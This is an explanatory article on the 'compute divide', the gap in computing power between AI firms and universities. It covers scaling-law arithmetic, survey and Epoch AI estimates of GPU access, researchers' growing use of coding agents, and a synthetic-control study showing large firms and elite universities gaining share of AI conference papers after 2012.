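# The compute divide: how the cost of computing power concentrates machine learning and AI safety research

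## What is the compute divide, and why did deep learning create one?

The compute divide is the gap in access to computing power between large technology firms and universities, and between richer and poorer universities, in research on artificial intelligence (AI). Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named the gap in *The De-democratization of AI*, which reported that large firms and top-ranked universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since 2012. "Compute" means the computing power used to train, run or study an AI model. Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from a programmer's rules. Compute matters because deep learning, the most successful branch of machine learning, takes a very large amount of arithmetic.

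### Training a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. An input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's output represents an answer. Deep learning uses networks with many layers.

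The parameters start out random, so the network's first answers are worthless. Training then repeats one cycle. The computer runs some examples through the network (the forward pass) and measures how far its answers are from the right ones, which researchers call the loss. It then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would change the loss (the backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step is simple, but training takes an enormous number of them.

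Nearly all of the computation in a neural network is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications inside a layer do not depend on one another, so a chip can do them at the same time. A general-purpose processor, or CPU, has a few complex cores, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, has many simple ones that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, because drawing video game graphics requires it. Researchers began using GPUs for AI in the late 2000s.

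A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second.

A training run produces a file of parameters, also called weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, but compute remains a constraint because they still need the hardware to run a large one. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through an online service, if at all. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

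### The 2012 ImageNet contest

For a long time, few people working on image recognition used neural networks. Ahmed and Wahed quote a 2009 judgement that deep learning was "too slow for large-scale applications". A contest based on ImageNet changed that. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes ImageNet as a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled images. From 2010, its organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same images and was scored on the same test set, usually by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses.

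Nobody entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The winners used hand-designed image features, and the best error rate of those two years was 25.8%. The only deep network entered in 2012, now known as AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%. The runner-up had 26.2%, according to the ranking reproduced in *Deep Image* (2015). A year later, the vast majority of entries were deep networks. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification track.

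Hardware was only part of the explanation. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, credits the winners with both an efficient GPU implementation and a new training technique called "dropout". The winners' paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012), likewise describes the GPU code as a way to speed up training and dropout as a way to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely. The contest results don't show how many of the ten points came from each. But training a network of 60 million parameters on more than a million images takes a lot of arithmetic, and speed was the objection people had raised in 2009. The winners worked at the University of Toronto, so the divide did not begin with firms that owned machines nobody else could get.

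The compute divide opened after 2012. Before then, according to Ahmed and Wahed, researchers mostly used the same general-purpose processors. Available compute doubled about every two years, a pace known as Moore's law, so there was little reason to risk investing in specialised hardware, and groups competed mainly on their ideas. This is surely a bit idealised, as some laboratories must always have had better machines than others. Training on GPUs was fairly uncommon until 2014. Between 2014 and 2016, runs on 10 to 100 GPUs became common, and from 2016 firms could also use chips designed for the purpose, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. Ahmed and Wahed cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind. By comparison, the robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, the largest in the world, had an annual budget of $90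 million.

### Why bigger runs gave better results

Unequal access to machines divides researchers only because extra machines bring a benefit. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured that benefit for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly as the number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute increased, provided that the other two were not limiting it. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

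The relationship is a power law: multiply the input by a fixed factor, and the loss falls by a fixed percentage. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. For well-spent compute C the fit is

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

so that ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That is a cut of 11%, and the next cut of 11% costs ten times as much again. Halving the loss takes about 2²⁰ times the compute, roughly a million. Kaplan and colleagues add that the curve must flatten somewhere before the loss reaches zero.

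This curve made large runs attractive because a laboratory could forecast what a bigger run would achieve before paying for it. The curve also shows steep diminishing returns, since a group with a tenth of the compute ends up with a loss only about 12% higher. Whether that gap excludes the smaller group depends on what the field rewards. Where a contest or benchmark ranks entries by the best score, a small lead is enough to win.

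The size of a run follows from a rule of thumb that Kaplan and colleagues also give. With N parameters and D training tokens,

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, explains that the 6 comes from counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes 2 FLOP to find how the loss depends on a layer's inputs and 2 more to find how it depends on the layer's parameters, for a total of 6.

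GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A single chip that sustained 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need a century for that, and a thousand such chips would need about five weeks. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations of three models from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight family, and found totals 1.12 to 1.20 times the rule's figure. An error of that size doesn't matter when comparing runs that differ by factors of a thousand.

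The rule also means that, on a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size. They recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they took the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and used it to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text (20 tokens for each parameter). Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks and was cheaper to run. A better idea can therefore replace some compute, but finding this one took more than 400 training runs, which few university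 groups could have paid for.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs kept growing. An analysis from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular. CSET expected growth to slow soon because of cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. According to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the largest runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. On these figures, compute doubled about every five months from 2012 to 2020 and about every seven months over the next five years. The true slowdown may be smaller, because 10²⁶ is a lower bound.

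### Counting papers

To find out whether this changed who does the research, people have mostly counted conference papers. Conferences matter more in computer science than in other sciences, where careers usually depend on journal articles. Ahmed and Wahed explain that conferences are the primary venue for shaping the direction of computer science research, and that conference papers weigh heavily when a university decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. A department that drops out of the top conferences therefore loses some of its influence over what the field works on, and its younger staff lose the publications they need for promotion.

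Bibliometric evidence comes from publication records, which show who wrote a paper, which institutions the authors listed, and who later cited it. It can cover many papers at once, such as the 171,394 from 57 conferences that Ahmed and Wahed used. But it misses results that firms keep secret, and an author's affiliation does not show whose machines ran the experiments.

Papers with several authors can also be counted in different ways. Whole counting gives one full credit to every institution, or group of institutions, that appears on a paper. Fractional counting divides one credit among the paper's authors, then divides each author's share among that author's affiliations.

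Ahmed and Wahed give the example of a hypothetical paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and one co-author who works only at Google. LeCun belonged to both New York University and Facebook. Fractional counting gives each author half the paper and splits LeCun's half equally between the university and Facebook, so firms receive 3/4 of a paper and universities 1/4. Under whole counting by group, firms and universities each receive 1, so the paper is counted twice.

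The two methods can make the same trend look quite different. For example, a conference might have 100 papers, all from universities. Some years later it again has 100 papers, each with four authors, but half of them now have one author from a firm. By whole counting, firms have gone from 0 papers to 50 while universities still have all 100, so nobody seems to have lost anything. By fractional counting, firms have 12.5 papers and universities have 87.5. Whole counting measures how many papers firms contributed to, but fractional counting is better for judging whether one group has displaced another, because its credits always add up to the number of papers.

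### Fixed inequality and cumulative advantage

Scientists have long had unequal equipment, which does not by itself imply that the gap will grow. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how an advantage can grow. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who said they got too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that lesser-known scientists had made independently. He named the pattern after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. He saw it among institutions too, where centres of proven excellence get far larger resources and attract the most promising students. He already noted that this matters more as research comes to need expensive, centralised equipment.

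The general process is cumulative advantage, in which a lead in resources or recognition makes a larger lead later more likely. Merton adds in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) that the gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes".

Suppose one laboratory has ten times as many GPUs as another, and still has ten times as many a decade later. This inequality may be unfair and may show in every year's publications, but it is fixed. Under cumulative advantage, the extra GPUs lead to results that attract talented staff and money for more GPUs, and the ratio grows from ten to fifteen to thirty.

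Figures from a single date cannot show whether a gap feeds itself, however large the gap is. In his 1968 paper, Merton cited a count in which ten institutions received 38% of federal support in 1962. In a later paper, he reported that ten universities received about 28% of federal money for academic research in 1981. The two counts may not cover the same money, so it is uncertain whether the share fell, but they do not show a gap that kept widening. Showing that the AI divide feeds itself would likewise require figures from several dates, and evidence that an early lead helped to produce the later one.

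Claims about concentration also need to specify what is concentrated. Compute is concentrated if a few organisations control most of the chips, publications if a few write a large share of the papers, and leading results if a few produce most of the heavily cited papers, the best benchmark scores or the most capable models. Paper counts are a poor proxy for leading results because citations are so unevenly distributed. Merton reports a tally of some 19 million articles from 1961 to 1980 in which 0.3% had more than a hundred citations, while 58% of those with any citations had exactly one. The three kinds of concentration can also move in opposite directions. If a firm bought most of the chips, built the best models and stopped publishing, compute and leading results would become more concentrated, while universities' share of papers would rise.

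## How large is the gap in computing power, and is it growing?

In April 2024, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, which are Nvidia GPUs for data centres. Comparing a whole company with one person exaggerates the gap, but it is still enormous in a fairer comparison.

### Firms and universities

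*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, while the better-equipped ones could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, the newest generation at the time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, or renting machines from a company such as Amazon. Price may explain much of this. A machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. University machines have queues, though, and one respondent reported waits of up to two or three days. In addition, 41% said their cluster could not spread a job over several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

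The survey had only 50 respondents, reached through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and researchers who were short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer. But a much larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found the same number. It examined 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models trained on broad data, which other people then adapt) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among papers that gave a figure, the median was four GPUs.

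Four GPUs is probably a bit low, because Hao and colleagues also asked first authors how many they had used. For 46% of the 140 papers with both figures, the author gave a higher number than the paper did, and for 15% a lower one. Some of the extra GPUs ran experiments that were left out of the paper. The number of GPUs did not differ significantly between academic and industrial papers, so a typical published paper from a firm does not involve a giant training run either. When the measure was the total speed of the chips instead of their number, firms stood out at the top of the range.

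The best figures for the largest developers are estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers and counts all the chips they use for research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers). The counts are in H100-equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many low-precision operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

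| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models that Nvidia sold each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 gives 1.64 million chips, which is close to the power-based estimate. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors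 how much power it thought Anthropic had. For Google DeepMind and Meta, outsiders don't know how the parent company divides its chips between the AI laboratory and its other uses.

About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, which left about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. That is enough to give about 220,000 researchers the equivalent of four H100s each, while a typical academic had four slower GPUs.

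### A month on four H100s

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, a model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. How far would an academic group get with four H100s? What follows is arithmetic, not a measurement. An H100 has a peak speed of about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable guess at the useful speed. Four of them manage 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and the Grok 4 run would take

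5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹¹ seconds

or roughly 10,000 years. At the same useful speed per chip, OpenAI's entire fleet could do it in a little over eight days, if OpenAI stopped serving customers and could somehow make all its data centres work as one machine.

In 30 days, the four H100s perform about 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the 6 × N × D rule becomes

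120 × N² ≈ 4.1 × 10²¹

This gives a model of about 6 billion parameters trained on about 120 billion tokens.

Measurements suggest that the assumed speed is slightly too low. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of well-known models on different sets of GPUs and extrapolated to the full run. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, needs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At the assumed speed, training it would take 94 days on four H100s, but they estimate 69. At their faster speed, a month would be enough to train a model of about 7 billion parameters.

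A model of that size would have been a major project in 2019, and it is still large enough for controlled comparisons of training methods. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic groups give up on such experiments too readily because they assume they can't afford them. Only 17% of their survey respondents trained language or vision models from scratch on large data, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Most respondents used their GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. But a month on four H100s is a long time for one experiment, since a comparison needs at least two runs and a mistake in the third week means starting again.

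### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. These "hyperscalers" run data centres on a huge scale, and four of them rent out capacity to others. The figures probably miss some owners, and ownership is a poor guide to who does AI research with the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose which adverts and posts people see.

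Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. The combined share depends on how quickly new chips go into service. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the medians in the table add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of the compute in operation if installation takes three months (about 16 million running) and 51% if it takes six months (about 12 million running).

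The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, cloud customers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics. So most of the compute that universities lack isn't training frontier models. They could in principle rent some of it, but they have to outbid other customers. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. Epoch AI also reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Growth at the largest developers therefore makes compute more expensive for universities that rent it.

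### Rich and poor universities

The gap among universities is harder to measure, because the most systematic figures cover money rather than chips. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* collects data from North American computing departments that grant PhDs. In 2025, median research spending from outside sources was $9.2 million across 93 American departments. A department at the 10th percentile spent $2.0 million and one at the 90th percentile spent $36.8 million, over 18 times as much. Most of this money pays for people and other costs rather than hardware, but it still shows which departments could afford a cluster. A server with eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2024, which is an eighth of the poorer department's annual outside-funded research spending and less than 1% of the richer one's.

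Research-intensive universities, which the American Carnegie classification labels R1, had a median of $11.4 million. The next tier, R2, had a median of $3.4 million, and even an R2 department at the 90th percentile ($7.9 million) spent less than the median R1 department. Only 11 R2 departments answered, so the R2 figures are uncertain. Department size also explains a lot of the spread. Departments with up to 25 tenure-track professors had a median of $3.25 million, compared with $20.6 million for those with 51 to 75. The totals differ sixfold, but the amounts per professor are closer, at roughly $250,000 in the small departments and $330,000 in the large ones, assuming each department is in the middle of its size band. The difference per professor may be larger if small departments cluster near the top of their band. For compute, the total matters more than the amount per professor, because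 a training run needs many chips in one place and 60 professors can share a cluster that none of them could buy alone.

Some countries and programmes offer shared machines, so researchers can get compute without buying it. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that R1 researchers made up about 71% of the users of American national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Khandelwal and colleagues heard from one professor at an American liberal arts college that had four desktop GPUs and no cluster. The Taulbee Survey leaves out such colleges because they don't grant PhDs, so its percentiles understate the spread among universities.

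This gap may also be growing. In the 57 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025, the 90th percentile jumped from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the last year, while the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly moved. One jump is weak evidence, because the 90th percentile depends on the five or six largest budgets, and a few big grants could move it. But federal money shifted in the same direction. Allen and Taufer note that the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic computing research, made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025 with about the same total funding, so the average grant was larger.

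Allen and Taufer also describe how such a gap could widen over time. A university with proposal-writing staff, good machines and light teaching loads wins more grants, and the grants pay for more staff and machines. This closely matches Merton's idea of cumulative advantage. Allen and Taufer present it as a possibility that the field should investigate, and the spending figures alone cannot confirm it. Even the richest departments, however, spend far less than the developers. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic represents about $35 billion of investment, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 950 times what a department at the 90th percentile spends on research in a year.

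### How fast the gap is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, it doubles about every five months and grows more than 3,000-fold in five years.

Ordinary researchers have also gained a lot of compute, but far less. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found that the median speed of the hardware reported in papers at three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP) rose about 14-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 91 to 1,248 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP). The 2025 figure is almost exactly the speed of four A100s. This fits the surveys, in which researchers kept using a handful of GPUs and switched to newer ones as they came out.

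The 3,000-fold and 14-fold increases measure different things, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how much the gap has grown. The first is growth in the total arithmetic in the largest training runs, which can rise because a run uses more chips, faster chips or more time. The second is growth in the speed of the machines that authors chose to mention, with no record of how long they ran, and some of those authors work at firms. OpenAI's fleet is a closer match to the second figure because its size is also a measure of hardware speed. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later. That is about 17-fold, more than the median NLP paper gained in five years. It is fairly clear that the gap is growing, but not how fast, because this comparison sets one company's total against a single project's machines, and nobody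 has published a yearly series of compute per researcher for both sides.

### From compute to revenue and back

The gap is self-reinforcing only if the developers' compute helps them get more compute. This could happen if more compute lets a company train better models and serve more people, and the company spends what customers pay on more compute. A university has no such mechanism. If a department trains an excellent model and gives it away, it may earn citations and perhaps a grant, but no sales revenue to pay for the next cluster.

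Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

But revenue doesn't pay for all the computing. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing and took in only $4.5 billion. Investors covered the difference because they expected later sales. The loop therefore depends on investors' confidence as well as on customers, and it could slow abruptly if investors changed their minds.

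The developer with the most compute does not automatically pull away from the others. The same estimates put OpenAI at about 1.8 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 and about 1.5 times a year later. Their error bars are wide, but Anthropic's revenue and funding were certainly growing quickly from a smaller base of chips. That should not have happened if compute alone determined who got more compute. More plausibly, a company needs a great deal of compute to take part, and products, research and investors then determine who gains ground within the group. On this reading, the leading developers as a group still have a cumulative advantage over everyone else.

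The leaders cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips indefinitely. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. By Epoch AI's count, the amount of AI compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Money also limits growth. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five big owners' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them dependent on savings or outside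 money for further growth. A slowdown would make the gap widen less quickly, but the leaders would keep the chips they already have.

### AI agents as researchers

The second loop is newer. If AI systems can do part of the research, a developer's compute supplies labour as well as training runs, and better models make that labour more productive. The clearest published numbers come from the developers.

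OpenAI (2026) reported that at the start of 2026 its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents, programs that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Until June, their total working time had been less than the humans'.

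Much of the rise came in a few weeks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, notes that the median researcher's spending stayed around $150 a day into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. He guesses that OpenAI's staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had a better research assistant before anyone outside the company did. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the recent growth as a doubling roughly every month. That pace can't last long, since another year of it would bring the median researcher's spending to about $2.5 million a day.

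These figures are self-reported, and they measure the resources used in research rather than its results. An agent can work for hours on an idea that its supervisor then discards. Three agent-days are not equivalent to three days of a researcher's work, and the figures don't show how much faster OpenAI's research became. The prices also overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, but a university would have to pay them. At $600 a working day, an academic would spend the price of a machine with four A100s ($85,000 in 2024) in about seven months, and most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget.

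There is reason to doubt that this loop will keep accelerating. Economic models of technological growth usually assume that doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, speeds up progress by the same proportion every time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises Philip Trammell's objection that as research is divided among more workers, coordinating them and combining their results eventually becomes the obstacle. Ten thousand agents may not get an answer much sooner than a thousand if each experiment depends on the last one.

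Experiments also need chips. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If agents make ideas and code easy to produce, the supply of chips for testing them may become the main limit on research. That would hold back the developers, but it would hold back groups with four GPUs much more. Before agents, a clever graduate student with a small machine could at least compete on ideas and programming, but a developer with a million chips can now use agents for some of both.

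### Falling costs

Efficiency gains counteract the gap by making models cheaper to use. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, an experiment that needs $10,000 worth of model use today would cost about $120 in two years. This helps researchers who study or apply existing models. They also benefit because capabilities that only the best model has usually become widely available in less than a year.

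AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so a university with a flat budget can buy about 3.7 times as much compute after five years. That increase is far smaller than the growth in compute used for frontier training runs. It is also well below the 14-fold rise in the hardware reported in NLP papers, which suggests that those researchers found more money or better access as well.

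Better methods can make up for some missing hardware, as they did for Chinchilla. Khandelwal and colleagues used existing speed-up and memory-saving techniques to cut training time without changing the model or its training recipe. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. On four A100s, it would take 41 days with standard software settings, and it takes 18 with the best combination of techniques. In 9 of the 20 combinations of model and multi-GPU hardware they tried, the model didn't fit in memory with standard settings. The techniques made training possible in all 20.

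These memory-saving techniques probably help small groups most, because large developers have plenty of memory and engineers who already tune their software. Most other improvements help everyone in proportion to the compute they have. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, a university with four GPUs and OpenAI with a million can both do twice as much. The ratio stays the same, or grows if a large developer keeps the method secret.

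Efficiency gains keep lowering the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, such as GPT-3's, so more universities can eventually afford it. GPT-3's original training run would take four H100s about six years at the speed assumed above, and a training method ten times as efficient would cut that to about seven months. Efficiency helps less with matching the best model of the current year, because it has to outpace the growth in the leaders' compute, and the leaders use the same efficient methods.

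## Did publications shift toward large firms and top-ranked universities?

Large technology firms published a growing share of the papers at the main AI conferences during the 2010s, according to several independent counts. The evidence that top-ranked universities gained at the expense of lower-ranked ones is weaker. The firms' share seems to have stopped growing in the early 2020s.

### A comparison with the rest of computer science

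Most of the argument goes back to Ahmed and Wahed, who analyzed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten are AI conferences, covering machine learning, computer vision, language and AI in general. The other 47 cover subjects such as databases, security and robotics. For each conference and year, Ahmed and Wahed counted the papers with at least one author from a given group (whole counting). The groups include all firms, the 46 technology companies in the 2018 Fortune Global 500 list of the world's largest companies, and universities in five bands of the 2018 QS World University Rankings. They call the top 50 universities "elite".

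A before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because the mix of authors may have been changing in all of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed wanted to know what the AI conferences would have looked like without the 2012 ImageNet result, which they treat as a surprise that changed AI and left other subfields mostly alone. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the unaffected conferences from the change at the affected ones. It works only if both would otherwise have moved in parallel, and they could not confirm that. They used generalized synthetic control instead, which makes a separate forecast for each AI conference from the behaviour of the others. The model is

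Y_it = δ_it θ_it + x_it′β + λ_i′f_t + α_i + η_t + ε_it

If the group is elite universities, the terms mean the following:

- Y_it is the number of papers with an elite university author at conference i in year t.
- δ_it is 1 for an AI conference from 2012 onwards and 0 in every other case.
- θ_it is the unknown effect of deep learning's rise on that conference in that year.
- x_it is the conference's total number of papers, and β is the number of extra elite papers that come with each extra paper.
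- f_t stands for hidden trends that run through many conferences, and λ_i for how strongly conference i follows each of them.
- α_i is the conference's own constant level, and η_t is a shift that all conferences share in year t.
- ε_it is random variation.

The method first estimates β and the hidden trends from the 47 other conferences. It then uses the AI conferences' records from before 2012 to estimate how strongly each one follows those trends. Finally, it forecasts how many elite papers each AI conference would have had from 2012 to 2019, given its actual size. The estimated effect is the real count minus the forecast, averaged over conferences and years. The standard errors come from 2,000 rounds of simulated resampling.

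### The estimates

The 46 technology companies published 44.5 more papers per AI conference per year than forecast (standard error 2.2). Firms outside the Fortune list, such as Baidu, Nvidia and Uber, published 16.1 more (standard error 1.3), while large companies in other industries showed no clear change (−0.9, standard error 2.1). When Ahmed and Wahed left out the ten largest technology companies, the gain for all firms fell from 46.6 to 19.9, so those ten account for over half of it, though the rest also gained.

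Most of this happened late in the eight years, which the average doesn't show. The gap was small until 2014 and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. The ImageNet result came out in the autumn of 2012, after most of that year's conferences had chosen their papers, so a delay is unsurprising.

The table gives the main estimates and three reruns that change the counting method or the ranking. All figures are papers per conference per year relative to the forecast, with standard errors in parentheses.

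| Group | Whole counting, QS 2018 | Fractional counting, QS 2018 | Whole counting, US News 2018 | Whole counting, QS 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 (5.9) | +26.0 (8.0) | – | – |
| 46 technology firms | +44.5 (2.2) | +22.1 (1.2) | – | – |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 (4.5) | +18.3 (3.5) | +19.0 (4.1) | +36.9 (4.1) |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (6.7) | −6.1 (1.4) | +6.4 (2.5) | −6.1 (3.9) |
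| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (5.6) | −6.2 (1.4) | −7.1 (8.7) | −5.1 (4.8) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 (5.1) | −11.9 (1.2) | −14.9 (2.2) | −13.9 (5.1) |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 (1.5) | −7.1 (0.8) | −4.2 (3.3) | −6.4 (1.6) |

In the main version, elite universities gained almost as much as the technology firms, the next 150 universities showed no clear change, and those ranked 201 to 500 fell behind. The shortfall for universities ranked 201 to 300 is given in one place in the text as 8 papers fewer than expected, but this looks like a slip because the results table and introduction both give 14.

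Most of the firms' gain came from papers written with universities, which rose 41.4 (2.0) above the forecast, compared with 8.2 (1.6) for papers by firms alone. Firms worked mainly with elite universities, whose joint papers with firms rose 26.2 above the forecast, compared with 4.1 for universities ranked 301 to 500. Ahmed and Wahed describe this as six times more collaboration. But averaged over all conferences and years, elite universities had about four times as many joint papers with firms as the lower-ranked group. Relative to those averages, the elite universities' growth was about 1.6 times as large.

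The joint papers also explain a lot of the elite universities' own gain. If about 26 of their 40 extra papers had an author from a firm, only 14 did not. At the other end, universities ranked 301 to 500 gained four joint papers and still finished 5.6 below the forecast, so their papers without firms must have fallen roughly ten below it. (Each figure comes from a separate estimate, so these subtractions are approximate.)

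Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States showed no clear change, but they had few papers to begin with. The 55 on Ahmed and Wahed's list had 260 papers at AI conferences in twenty years, compared with 3,302 for Microsoft. A single university produced 157 of the 260.

### Checks on the firms' rise

Ahmed and Wahed ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They first pretended that the shock had hit two software engineering conferences, and technology firms' publications there stayed close to the forecast. They then pretended that it had hit the AI conferences in 2009 and found no significant effect between 2009 and 2012 (p = 0.34), which suggests that firms' publications were not already rising above the forecast before ImageNet. The published tests cover only technology firms. Tests for universities would have been more useful because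 those results are more fragile.

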